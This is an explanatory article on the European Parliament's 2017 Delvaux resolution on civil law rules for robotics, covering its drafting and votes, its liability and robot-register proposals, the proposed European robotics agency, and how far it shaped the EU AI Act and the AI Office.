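# The Delvaux report on robotics: its link to the EU AI Act, its proposed agency and "electronic personhood"

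## How the report was made and what Parliament adopted

The Delvaux report is a set of recommendations on the civil law of robotics. It is named after its rapporteur, the member who drafts a committee's report and steers it to the vote. She was Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the European Parliament (MEP) in the centre-left Socialists and Democrats group (S&D). The full Parliament amended the text and adopted it on 16 February 2017 as a resolution titled *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. MEPs asked above all for an EU law on who pays when a robot causes harm. Commentators often credit the resolution with starting the legislation that became the EU's AI Act of 2024. Many also remember it for proposing a European agency for robotics and a status of "electronic person" for robots, neither of which became law.

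The text went through three versions, and some well-known claims about it are true of one version but not the next. The first is Delvaux's draft report, dated 31 May 2016. Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) adopted the second, the Delvaux report proper, on 12 January 2017. The third is the resolution, the text that remained after the full Parliament voted on amendments.

### A request for a law

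With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose legislation, which the European Parliament and the national ministers in the Council then amend and adopt. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Parliament can ask the Commission for a proposal. The request needs a majority of all Parliament's members, so an absence or an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. In 2017 Parliament had 751 seats, so the threshold was 376.

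The Commission does not have to follow the recommendations, but it must give its reasons if it refuses (European Parliament, 2017). The resolution therefore placed no duty on anyone who builds, sells or owns a robot. In the explanatory statement to the *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017), JURI described the aim as paving the way for proposals that the Commission would eventually have to make.

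### From working group to plenary

JURI deals with civil law and with ethical questions about new technologies. On 20 January 2015 it decided to set up a working group on the legal questions raised by robotics and artificial intelligence. The group also included members of three other committees: industry, research and energy; internal market and consumer protection; and employment and social affairs. Its main task was to draft civil law rules, and it consulted outside experts. Delvaux's draft report followed in May 2016.

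Three pieces of research informed the resolution. The earliest is RoboLaw, an EU-funded project on how European law should treat robots, which published guidelines for regulators in 2014. The resolution does not name RoboLaw, so the project's influence is the hardest of the three to trace.

The second is *Ethical Aspects of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a May 2016 study for Parliament's Science and Technology Options Assessment panel (STOA). Cyber-physical systems are machines whose software senses and acts on the physical world. The resolution cites the study at the start, and a recital (one of the numbered reasons that precede the operative paragraphs) credits STOA's foresight unit with helping to draw up the ethical charter in the annex. The S&D group added both passages to JURI's January text by amendment in plenary.

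Nathalie Nevejans, a French legal scholar, wrote the third, the European Parliament's *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*. JURI had commissioned it to evaluate possible future rules. It came out in October 2016, too late to influence Delvaux's draft report but in time to influence the amendments.

Six committees then gave opinions in October and November 2016. The environment and health committee adopted its opinion by 61 votes to none. The employment committee was the most divided, with 36 in favour, 7 against and 9 abstentions. Parltrack, a website that compiles Parliament's procedural records, lists 926 amendments on the file.

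Much of the final wording comes from these opinions rather than from Delvaux. The industry committee supplied the principle that robots should complement human abilities and not replace them. The transport committee supplied the paragraph on how quickly a driver can take back control of an automated car. The internal market committee supplied the demand that people with robotic prostheses keep getting software updates.

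JURI adopted the report by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The full Parliament debated it on 15 February 2017, as recorded verbatim in the European Parliament's *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok* (2017). Delvaux opened by clarifying that robots are not human beings and that she wanted to support Europe's robotics industry. Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal who had drafted the internal market committee's opinion, thought the text mixed science fiction with a real need to settle liability. Angel Dzhambazki, of the conservative ECR group, thought any legislative proposal was premature, while Jan Philipp Albrecht, for the Greens, complained that the Commission was too hesitant.

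Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, replied for the Commission and did not promise a bill. He listed EU laws that already applied to robots, including those on machinery, product safety and data protection, and added that the Commission was already evaluating its product liability directive. He thought the issues needed wider consultation before anyone could conclude that new legislation was necessary.

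### What the resolution contains

The resolution has 35 recitals, 68 numbered paragraphs and an annex. Parliament's central request, in paragraph 65, is for a directive on civil law rules on robotics. A directive is an EU law that member states carry out through national laws. Parliament wanted the new rules to cover developments foreseeable over the next 10 to 15 years, with guidelines and codes of conduct alongside them.

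MEPs were concerned about a gap in the law of civil liability, the duty to compensate someone for harm. Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, an injured person had to prove the damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between the two. A robot that learns from its own experience may cause harm that nobody foresaw, and the victim may then be unable to prove a defect and have no obvious person to sue.

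Parliament named two possible approaches to liability for harm caused by robots. Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only the damage and its link to the robot's harmful functioning. Under the resolution's "risk management approach", liability falls on whoever was able to minimise the risk, whether or not that person was negligent. Parliament did not choose between them and asked the Commission for an in-depth evaluation first. It did say that, except for damage to property, the new law should not limit what victims can recover merely because a machine caused the harm. The annex also proposes compulsory insurance backed by a fund, and Parliament asked the Commission to study several further options, including electronic personality.

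Parliament also wanted an EU-wide register of advanced robots, so that people could trace a machine after an accident. Registration would apply only "where relevant and necessary for specific categories of robots". The Commission would decide which categories those were, and a new agency might run the register.

Such a scheme needs a definition. Parliament asked the Commission to propose one that took account of five characteristics of a "smart robot":

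- it acquires autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment, and it trades and analyses those data;
- it learns from experience and interaction, a criterion that Parliament marked as optional;
- it has "at least a minor physical support";
- it adapts its behaviour and actions to its environment;
- it is not alive in the biological sense.

The third item matters most for what came later. Read naturally, it excludes software without a body of its own, such as a loan-scoring program or a website chatbot. The drafting is loose, though. The annex also has a second list, of four characteristics, which makes learning a requirement rather than an option and omits the point about biological life.

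The resolution's ethical principles apply to AI in general, while the register and most of the passages on specific sectors concern physical machines. In paragraph 12, for example, MEPs wrote that it should always be possible to give the reasons for any decision made with the help of AI that substantially affects people's lives. In the same paragraph, they called for a "black box" in advanced robots to record what the machine did and the logic behind it.

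Those sector passages are in paragraphs 24 to 40. Parliament thought the car industry had the most urgent need for common rules, because differing national approaches would hold back self-driving vehicles. For drones, it asked the Commission to examine a compulsory tracking and identification system. MEPs thought care robots could free carers from routine tasks, but that replacing people with robots "could dehumanise caring practices". In surgery, Parliament said, a human surgeon should always plan the treatment and take the final decision to carry it out.

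Parliament's most concrete recommendation was to create independent bodies that could maintain and repair implants and prostheses when the original supplier no longer did so. Manufacturers would have to give these bodies the devices' design instructions, including source code, much as publishers deposit books in a national library.

The annex ends with a Charter on Robotics, which contains a code for robotics engineers, a code for robotics research ethics committees, a "licence" for designers and a "licence" for users. The code for engineers is expressly voluntary. It starts from beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice, four principles familiar from medical ethics. Parliament voted on each principle separately in plenary and approved beneficence, that robots should act in the best interests of humans, by 606 votes to 12.

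The two licences are lists of rules of conduct, and the Charter provides for no authority to issue or withdraw them. Under the licences, designers should build in kill switches, make the robot's decisions traceable and ensure that people can recognise a robot as a robot. They should also get a favourable opinion from an ethics committee before testing a robot in a real environment. Users may not turn a robot into a weapon. Parliament asked the Commission to take the Charter's principles into account when it proposed laws on robotics, and the Charter's contents could have become binding only through such laws.

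### Which vote count is right

Sources give three different results for the final vote. Parliament's press service and Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* reported 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The summary in the Legislative Observatory, Parliament's public database of procedures (*Civil law rules on robotics*), gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, and Parltrack repeats those figures. The third result is 313 to 285, also with 20 abstentions.

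The official minutes settle the matter. In the Polish edition, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), each figure belongs to a different vote of the same day:

| What MEPs voted on | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The resolution as a whole | 396 | 123 | 85 |
| Keeping the word "strictly" in a recital on existing liability law | 451 | 138 | 20 |
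| Deleting the option of electronic personality | 285 | 313 | 20 |
| Keeping the call for a debate on basic income | 286 | 328 | 8 |
| Keeping the recital on a robot tax | 288 | 302 | 22 |

The correct result is 396 to 123, as the list of names in the minutes confirms. The Observatory's figure appears two lines above the final vote in the table of results, so somebody probably copied the wrong line. The third figure, 313 votes, cannot be right because an Article 225 request needs 376. The actual vote exceeded that threshold by 20.

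All but one of the S&D members who took part voted in favour, as did most of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). The liberal ALDE group voted 43 to 10 against, and most of the ECR group abstained.

### Basic income and the robot tax

Plenary removed three items from JURI's text. The one that drew most attention concerned basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Delvaux's draft report had urged member states to consider it seriously. JURI softened this to a call for an "inclusive debate" on employment models and on the future of tax and social systems, including the possible introduction of a general basic income. Delvaux still counted this as a success, announcing on Twitter on the day of the committee vote that her report included the debate. MacSurfer's *Robot kill switches & legal status* (2017) reproduces the post.

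Delvaux defended the passage in the plenary debate. She argued that nobody could predict whether robots would destroy more jobs than they created, so Parliament should prepare for both outcomes. If work became scarce, she said, people would still need enough to live on with dignity. She asked for a rational discussion, informed by studies, of a universal income and ways to finance it, and she did not want the discussion rejected before it had begun. Michał Boni, an EPP member who spoke for the civil liberties committee, preferred programmes to help workers through the transition.

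ALDE and the EPP asked for a separate vote on the passage, and Parliament rejected it by 328 votes to 286. The first half of the same paragraph, which asks the Commission to analyse how automation could affect social security systems, passed with 582 votes. Agence Europe reported that Delvaux tweeted afterwards that she was disappointed by a "coalition of the right" that refused an open debate. She still voted for the resolution.

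No version of the text proposed a robot tax, although newspapers also reported that MEPs had "rejected a robot tax". In her draft report, Delvaux suggested considering whether companies should report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, for the purposes of tax and social security contributions. The employment committee took up a similar idea in its opinion. JURI then went further in a recital of its January text, where it wrote that the possibility of taxing the work a robot performs, or of charging a fee for using one, "should be examined" as a way to pay for retraining people who had lost their jobs.

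The recital on a robot tax only recommended examining the idea, and recitals do not make requests. But Kaja Kallas, who spoke for the industry committee, warned in the debate that such a tax would "simply kill innovation". MEPs voted 302 to 288 to delete the recital. They voted 309 to 301 to keep the next one, which warned that robotics may concentrate wealth and influence in the hands of a minority.

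The third deletion attracted little notice. It removed the last option JURI had listed for the Commission to study, a way for consumers to collectively claim compensation from the makers of malfunctioning machines. Parliament kept the option listed just before it, electronic personality.

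## Whether the resolution started the EU's AI legislation

The Commission never proposed the directive on robotics that Parliament had requested. On 21 April 2021 it instead proposed a regulation on artificial intelligence, which became the AI Act. Parliament's own research service has traced that law back to 2017. Madiega (2021) wrote in *Artificial intelligence act* that Parliament, "leading the EU-level debate", had used its robotics recommendations to call for "an EU framework for AI". Madiega (2024) repeated the sentence almost word for word once the Act was law. The law firm Michalsons, on an undated page, calls the Delvaux report "the first step in the EU law-making process". Parliament's vote on 16 February 2017 obliged the Commission only to reply, but a blog post from that April, *European Commission outlined next steps towards new EU rules in robotics* (2017), reported that the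 Commission itself had voted for the new law that day.

In 2017 the same research service had described the request more narrowly. According to *New laws needed for robots* (Mańko, 2017), Parliament wanted civil law rules "governing in particular questions of liability and ethics of robotics". The resolution partly supports both descriptions. Paragraph 51 asks for a law on legal questions about "robotics and AI", while the formal request in paragraph 65 mentions only robotics. But the text is mostly about who pays for accidents, so "an EU framework for AI" overstates its scope, probably partly because of hindsight.

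The claim that the resolution "started" EU AI law is partly true if it means that the resolution came first. It is doubtful if it means that the resolution caused the Commission to propose the AI Act, and there is little evidence for it if it means that the Act's rules derive from the resolution.

### Was it first?

On the day of the vote, the centre-right EPP Group's *AI* (2017) called the European Parliament "the first parliament to debate robotics and artificial intelligence". Commissioner Moedas had been more careful the day before, saying that Parliament would be, to his knowledge, "one of the first" to have a clear and comprehensive position, according to the European Parliament's record of the debate. Ádám Kósa, who spoke for the employment committee, thought the report could be a first step towards the EU and its member states taking the questions seriously.

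The EPP's claim is wrong. A British House of Commons committee had published a report titled *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* in October 2016. The European Parliament itself had adopted a resolution on civilian drones in October 2015, and its 2017 resolution cites the earlier one. According to a recital in the 2017 resolution, the US, Japan, China and South Korea were considering regulation of robotics and AI and had already acted to some extent.

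EU law already covered some uses of AI before the resolution. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, restricted decisions about people based solely on automated processing. Some of the research behind the resolution was also older. According to a National Law Review article by the law firm Covington & Burling, Parliament based the resolution on reports from the EU-funded RoboLaw project and took its definition of a smart robot from RoboLaw's five features of robots: autonomy, human-robot interaction, nature, environment and task. The two lists match only loosely, since Parliament's leaves out task and adds learning.

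Moedas's "one of the first" is better supported. Parliament asked for legislation in February 2017, and the first Council call for common AI rules that Madiega lists came that October. The survey *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) counts the resolution among the prominent EU developments and describes the initiatives of 2018 and 2019 as coming after it, but does not suggest that it caused them. Other writers leave the resolution out. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), for example, begins its account of the EU's approach in 2018, when 25 European countries signed a declaration of cooperation on AI.

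Parliament's later publicity made it less clear whether the resolution started the legislation. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Parliament leads the way on first set of EU rules* reports on three resolutions that MEPs adopted in October 2020 and describes Parliament as "among the first institutions" to recommend what AI rules should include.

### Did it lead the Commission to propose the AI Act?

Moedas told MEPs in February 2017 that the Commission was already consulting on liability for autonomous systems, as part of a plan for a European data economy published the month before. He also wanted any legislation to be "technologically neutral", which was hard to reconcile with a directive on robots.

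The Commission's written reply followed on 16 May 2017. Parltrack lists it as SP(2017)310 and marks the procedure as completed. By Covington's account, the Commission offered mainly studies and programmes:

- It would examine how far the product liability directive could cover advanced robots, and whether a liability regime based on risk was feasible.
- An evaluation of the machinery directive might lead to new safety requirements for autonomous robots.
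- It would set up cross-border corridors for testing automated cars.
- It would consider whether legal definitions of robots were necessary at all.

Some of this work, including the evaluation of the product liability directive, was under way before Parliament voted. The account does not mention a plan for a general law on AI.

In October 2017 the heads of government, meeting as the European Council, asked the Commission for a European approach to AI. The Commission responded in April 2018 with a strategy based on investment, skills and ethical guidance, and added a coordinated plan with the member states in December. An expert group it appointed published voluntary ethics guidelines in April 2019. Two years after the resolution, the Commission had still not proposed an AI law. Madiega calls this a "soft-law approach".

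*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) traces the first public sign of this kind of regulation to "a cryptic few sentences" in a Commission paper for a leaders' meeting in Sibiu, Romania, in May 2019. Ursula von der Leyen then promised AI legislation that summer in the political guidelines for her Commission presidency bid. Her Commission published a White Paper in February 2020 and consulted the public on it. Agence Europe's *Idea of a European artificial intelligence agency is controversial in European Parliament* describes the February package as a way to open discussion, with possible legislative proposals by the end of the year. The Commission published its proposal in April 2021.

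In the explanatory memorandum, the statement of reasons at the front of the AI Act proposal, the European Commission wrote that the proposal "delivers on the political commitment by President von der Leyen". The summary of its *Impact Assessment of the Regulation on Artificial intelligence* (2021) also ties the framework to the Commission's work programme for 2020. The memorandum's account of Parliament's contribution starts with the resolutions of October 2020.

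Those resolutions are the best evidence that the Delvaux resolution started the EU's AI legislation. *European Parliament adopts resolutions on AI*, an update from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, describes all three. Iban García del Blanco, a Spanish socialist, drafted one that urged binding obligations for AI and robotics, including software and data. Axel Voss, a German EPP member, drafted one that would make operators of high-risk AI strictly liable for damage. The third, by Stéphane Séjourné, concerned intellectual property. Parliament adopted Voss's text by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to Parltrack.

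The European Parliament (2020) listed its 2017 resolution in the opening lines of that text, among the documents it had taken into account. Voss is also a link between the episodes. In 2017, as the EPP's spokesman on legal affairs, he said of the robotics resolution, "We are launching a debate". He later became a shadow rapporteur on the AI Act, one of the members who follow a file for their political group and negotiate its text. A recital in the 2017 resolution says that it was appropriate "to start with civil liability issues", so its supporters evidently expected more to follow.

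Parliament's 2020 requests also carried more political weight because von der Leyen had promised in 2019 to answer its formal requests for legislation with a legislative act. Her predecessor's Commission was not bound by such a promise and answered the 2017 request with a letter.

This makes the resolution part of the AI Act's background but does not show that it caused the Act. Lists of earlier documents are routine in parliamentary texts, and the same list includes the Commission's White Paper. Timing is a bigger problem for the causal claim. Von der Leyen had promised a law more than a year before the October 2020 votes, so those votes cannot explain her promise. Crediting the 2017 resolution therefore requires connecting it to the change of course in 2019. Some influence is plausible, because the Commission had studied Parliament's request closely enough to answer it. But the Commission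 does not make the connection in its memorandum, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius begin their account of the proposal's background with the Sibiu paper.

### Do the AI Act's rules come from it?

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring. High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, must meet requirements for data quality, testing and cybersecurity, among others, before they go on the market. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to transparency rules, and most other systems face no new requirements. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models.

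The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans took effect in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Under the original timetable, most duties for high-risk systems were to start in August 2026, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law in August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to postpone these high-risk duties.

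Several of the Act's rules resemble passages in the resolution:

| Subject | Resolution of 2017 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | An EU register of advanced robots, for categories that the Commission would choose | An EU database in which providers register high-risk systems |
| Knowing that one faces a machine | Designers should make robots identifiable as robots | Providers must ensure that people know when they are interacting with AI |
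| Records | A "black box" in advanced robots | Automatic logs in high-risk systems |
| Human control | Humans should have control over intelligent machines at all times | Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them |
| Explanations | It should always be possible to give the reasons for a decision that substantially affects someone | A right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems |
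| Testing | Common criteria for choosing areas where experiments with robots are allowed | Supervised "sandboxes" for trying out AI systems |

Delvaux told the plenary that she wanted zones in Europe where all sorts of robots could be tested at full scale in real life. *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* (2024) describes the Act's sandboxes as a way to test AI "under real conditions in controlled environments". This is much the same idea, although a sandbox is an arrangement with a regulator and need not be a place.

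The two registers have less in common. Parliament wanted a register to trace robots after accidents, and one option in the resolution would have given each machine a number linking it to a compensation fund. Under the AI Act, a provider registers a type of system before selling it, and the entry is unrelated to compensation.

The differences in purpose are larger. The resolution is mainly about compensation after harm has occurred, while the AI Act sets out what providers must do beforehand and does not settle who pays a victim. They also regulate different things. The Commission's 2021 proposal defined an AI system as "software". A loan-scoring program is high-risk under the AI Act but fell outside Parliament's definition of a smart robot. A recital in the resolution calls for human control and verification in "automated and algorithmic decision-making", but the formal request contains no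 rules for such software.

In 2017, Parliament did not sort AI by level of risk or ask for a list of banned systems. The resolution's "risk management approach" is only a rule for deciding who is liable. Agence Europe attributes the AI Act's risk-based approach to the Commission, and Madiega notes that the Council also asked for one in 2020.

Even the close matches are weak evidence that the resolution led to the Act, because both texts draw on older EU law and would look alike even if the Act's drafters had never read the resolution. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius traced much of the draft Act's wording to a 2008 decision that serves as a template for EU product safety laws. The Act's main enforcers, the market surveillance authorities, also come from product law. Parliament drew on the same body of law in 2017 when it said that a robot should need certification in only one member state,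 backed by effective market surveillance.

The duties for high-risk systems have another documented source. *From Bias to Accountability* (2025) links these duties, set out in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, to the seven principles in the expert group's 2019 guidelines, which include human oversight and transparency. Parliament's earlier work may have influenced the guidelines, but both ideas were common in writing on AI ethics by then, so their appearance in both documents is weak evidence of influence.

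The AI Act did not adopt several proposals peculiar to the resolution, including the compensation fund, compulsory insurance, model licences for designers and users, and independent bodies to maintain prostheses. Most of the ideas the two texts share were easy to find elsewhere, so they are weak evidence that the resolution started the legislation. Mondaq's 2020 legal commentary *The European Parliament legal regime for AI in the works* called Parliament's 2017 recommendations "quite generic". That description fits many of the passages that resemble the AI Act, though not the liability section, which sets out detailed options for insurance and funds.

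Parliament had a much clearer influence on the Act after 2021, when it could amend the Commission's text. According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), the Act began as a product safety law, and Parliament insisted on adding protection for fundamental rights despite pressure from the Commission. One example is the right to an explanation, which the Commission had not proposed. It is also among the closest matches to the resolution, which sets out the same principle in paragraph 12. If anything passed from the 2017 text into the Act, it may have come through these amendments, although MEPs could just as easily have taken the idea of a right to an explanation from debates over the GDPR.

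### What happened to the liability law

The law Parliament had requested was on liability. The Commission dealt with liability separately from the AI Act, in what it called a "staged approach" (European Commission, 2021), and split the work between two directives.

The first was the AI Liability Directive. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment Report* (2022) accompanied the proposal of 28 September 2022 on "adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence". Non-contractual liability is liability to someone with whom one has no contract, such as a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot. The directive would have helped victims prove their case. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system to do harm. Victims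 would still have had to show fault, so the proposal was weaker than the strict liability for high-risk AI that Parliament had requested in 2020, and weaker than one of the two approaches it had left open in 2017. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that the member states and Parliament were unlikely to agree.

The second directive, the new Product Liability Directive, was adopted in 2024. It replaces the 1985 directive that Parliament had found inadequate for robots that learn. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. It keeps strict liability for manufacturers and treats software, including AI, as a product. When deciding whether a product was defective, a court must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. If technical complexity makes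 proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, or its link to the damage, once the victim has shown that it is likely.

These provisions address the difficulty of proof that MEPs described in 2017 and are closer to the resolution's central concern than anything in the AI Act. But the Commission was already evaluating the old directive when Parliament voted, so the resolution did not start that work either. The new directive covers products in general. It does not create a separate regime for robots or require insurance for them.

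## The proposed European agency for robotics and AI

In a short section of the resolution headed "A European Agency", the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a European Agency for Robotics and Artificial Intelligence that would give EU and national authorities "technical, ethical and regulatory expertise". MEPs reasoned that robots would cross borders, especially in transport, and that Europe needed coherent rules so that companies could sell and use them throughout the Union.

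### The job Parliament had in mind

The agency's staff would have been regulators working with outside technical and ethical experts. They would have monitored the uses of robotics across all sectors, identified standards for best practice and recommended new rules where appropriate. Parliament also wanted the Commission to report every year on developments in robotics and any action needed in response, whether or not the agency existed.

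Running the EU register of advanced robots was a further possibility, and Parliament asked the Commission to investigate whether the agency should do it.

Parliament did not ask for the agency to have the power to fine companies or ban robots. Its vaguest task, "addressing potential consumer protection issues", could perhaps include enforcement, but nothing else in the text supports that reading. The European Aviation Safety Agency, which certifies aircraft designs, offered a stronger model, and MEPs cited the regulation on it in their paragraph on drones. The robotics agency would have been closer to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which in 2017 was a centre of expertise that mostly advised others.

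### How the request weakened

In her draft report, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), Delvaux asked outright for the agency. JURI softened the request before adopting its text in January 2017, and the softer version went into the resolution.

| Point | Draft report, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| The agency itself | "Calls for the creation" of one | "Asks the Commission to consider the designation" of one |
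| The robot register | The agency "should" manage it | The agency "could" manage it, "in case such an Agency is created" |
| Annual reports | From the Commission and the agency | From the Commission, and from the agency "if created" |
| Cost | No financial implications | Financial implications "if a new European agency is set up" |

The draft's line on cost is hard to reconcile with its own demand for "a proper budget", so the resolution improves on it there. "Designation" is also a looser word than "creation" and could cover giving the job to an existing body. But the editing was incomplete, because in paragraph 17 the resolution still argues that the state of robotics justifies giving "the European Agency" a budget and staff, as though the decision to have one had already been made.

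The agency was also a minor part of Parliament's formal request. Under Article 225, Parliament asked for a directive that followed the recommendations in the annex, which mentions the agency only as a possible manager of the register. The EU normally founds agencies by regulation, not by directive. The Commission could therefore have proposed the whole directive without proposing an agency.

Descriptions of the vote often omitted these qualifications. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) correctly reported on the day of the vote that MEPs had asked the Commission to "consider creating" an agency. Greens/EFA's press release of the same date, *EU Commission must create a legal framework* (2017), said Parliament had called "for the creation" of one, which is the draft's wording. Six months later Mańko, writing for Parliament's research service, went further and described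 an agency as something the requested rules should "establish".

### Who objected

Members of at least two political groups opposed the agency in committee. Marietje Schaake, a Dutch liberal, proposed deleting both paragraphs on the agency and the heading above them, according to Parltrack's *21 Amendments of Marietje SCHAAKE related to 2015/2103(INL)*. Christofer Fjellner, a Swedish member of the EPP, also proposed deleting both paragraphs, according to Parltrack's *4 Amendments of Christofer FJELLNER related to 2015/2103(INL)*. Other members probably did the same, since Parltrack's list for the whole file includes six amendments to the first paragraph and five to the second without replacement text, which is how Schaake's and Fjellner's deletions appear there.

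Neither member's amendments include reasons, but their other proposals suggest what the reasons may have been. Schaake wanted to remove the opening recital on Frankenstein's monster and the warning that AI might escape human control, and to say that a robot register "could" rather than "should" exist. She did not oppose rules in general, since she also proposed wording on transparency, accountability and developers' legal liability. Fjellner wanted to delete the paragraph on basic income and add a warning against blocking data flows.

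Other members wanted the agency to do more. One amendment put it in charge of the register, which the resolution kept as a possibility. Another suggested ethics committees "with special powers", perhaps inside the agency, and a third would have placed its headquarters in Greece. Parltrack's *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)* shows that Delvaux herself proposed that the agency award a certified "transparency label" to suppliers whose products and services guaranteed data transparency. The agency would then have made its own decisions about individual companies, but the resolution does not include the label.

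In the plenary debate, Charanzová told MEPs that they "must reject" a new EU agency. She made no separate argument about it, but her speech as a whole explains the objection. She thought the report exaggerated the dangers of robots, and she wanted legislators to deal with existing machines and ensure that ordinary single market rules applied to them. Commissioner Moedas's opening speech, as printed in the European Parliament's record, covered liability, testing, research funding and jobs but did not mention the agency.

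### The Commission's refusal

The Commission rejected the idea in its written reply of May 2017. According to Covington's account in the National Law Review, it considered an agency unnecessary and offered a high-level advisory body instead. In the same reply, the Commission had not yet decided whether robots needed new rules, or even a legal definition, so a permanent body to advise on such rules would have been hard to justify at that point.

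Parliament held a consultation on robotics and AI in 2017. Mondaq's *Europeans express positive views on AI and robotics* reports "strong support for a central EU regulatory body" in the preliminary results, partly to protect European values such as privacy. A regulatory body is more than Parliament had asked for. Because people chose whether to respond, the result is weak evidence of what Europeans in general wanted.

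In June 2018 the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which fits the description of the body it had offered. The group had 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. It wrote the 2019 ethics guidelines, recommendations on policy and investment, and a checklist developers could use to assess their own systems. Its work ended in 2020.

The group provided expert advice and best practice, which were part of the job Parliament had sketched. It had no budget or permanent staff of its own to monitor the market year after year. Its independence was also disputed. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained in 2019 that industry had too much weight in the group and that the group had dropped the "red lines" he had worked on, meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow.

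### Parliament asks again

MEPs returned to the subject in February 2019, in a resolution on industrial policy for AI and robotics, and this time they wanted more than an advisory role. A summary on Parltrack lists several supervisory tasks, including auditing impact assessments and the power to "approve or reject" uses of algorithms in highly sensitive fields such as private healthcare. Nobody had proposed such a veto for the agency suggested in 2017.

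García del Blanco's 2020 draft of the resolution on ethical rules for AI raised the agency again. One paragraph correctly stated that Parliament had asked the Commission in 2017 to "consider the designation" of an agency, though it left robotics out of the agency's name. The next paragraph urged the Commission to follow up. A recital went further and described Parliament as "continuing to call" for the agency's establishment, which the 2017 resolution had not quite done.

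The disagreement then resumed. Voss, who was drafting the parallel resolution on liability, moved to delete the recital, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2020/2012(INL)*. Luisa Regimenti, an Italian member then with the right-wing League, moved to delete the paragraph recalling the 2017 request, according to Parltrack's *15 Amendments of Luisa REGIMENTI related to 2020/2012(INL)*. Another amendment on Parltrack would have had the EU assess whether to give the work to "an existing European body". The resolution that Parliament adopted that October left open whether the Commission would coordinate national authorities or other EU bodies would be designated to do so.

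### From the AI Board to the AI Office

The Commission's AI Act proposal of April 2021 did not include an agency. It provided for a European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of national supervisory authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor and chaired by the Commission. The Board would have advised the Commission and helped national authorities apply the rules consistently. In a joint opinion that June, Europe's data protection authorities objected that the Commission's role in the Board was too dominant and called for the Board to have more autonomy.

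Parliament came closest to creating a real agency in June 2023, when its negotiating position proposed replacing the Board with a "European Artificial Intelligence Office". This would have been an independent EU body based in Brussels, with legal personality and a secretariat. It would have advised national authorities, coordinated their joint investigations and monitored how the law worked, while enforcement stayed mainly with the member states. The proposal was much firmer than the 2017 request because Parliament was now amending a bill and could write the body into law if the Council agreed.

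The Council did not agree to an independent body. The final Act has both a Board and an Office, but they differ from the earlier proposals. The European Artificial Intelligence Board consists of one representative from each member state, one of whom chairs it. The Commission set up the AI Office within DG CONNECT, its department for digital policy, by a decision of 24 January 2024. The Office serves as the Board's secretariat and attends its meetings without a vote.

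The Office's strongest powers concern general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, for which the 2021 proposal had no specific rules. Under the Act, only the Commission can supervise the providers of these models, and it does so through the Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require a provider to reduce a serious risk. As a last resort, it can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

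The Commission planned for about 140 staff when it launched the Office, and in 2025 it reported that the Office had more than 125. Not all of them work on supervision, since the Office also handles research policy, support for innovation and international cooperation. One of its units is called "Excellence in AI and Robotics".

The Act as adopted in 2024 also gives the Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company provides both. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments that would make the Office the only supervisor of those systems and extend its role to AI that forms part of very large online platforms and search engines.

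### Is the AI Office the agency under another name?

| | Agency in the 2017 resolution | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | Not mentioned, but EU agencies normally have it | None of its own; it is part of the Commission |
| Budget and staff | "A proper budget", regulators and outside experts | Commission money and staff; more than 125 people in 2025 |
| Independence | Separate from the Commission, if it followed the usual model | Answers to the Commission |
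| Advice or enforcement | Advice, monitoring and recommendations | Advice and coordination, plus enforcement against providers of general-purpose models |
| Scope | Robotics in all sectors, with AI in the title | Mainly general-purpose AI models, with some work on other AI and robotics |
| Register | Might run a register of advanced robots | The Commission runs the EU database of high-risk AI systems |

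The AI Office can reasonably be counted as a late success for Parliament's 2017 proposal, if judged by the work it does rather than by who employs its staff. Parliament wanted a central pool of expertise that would help national authorities, follow the technology across sectors and identify good practice, and the Office does all of this for AI. For instance, it organised the drafting of a code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its enforcement role goes well beyond what Parliament asked for.

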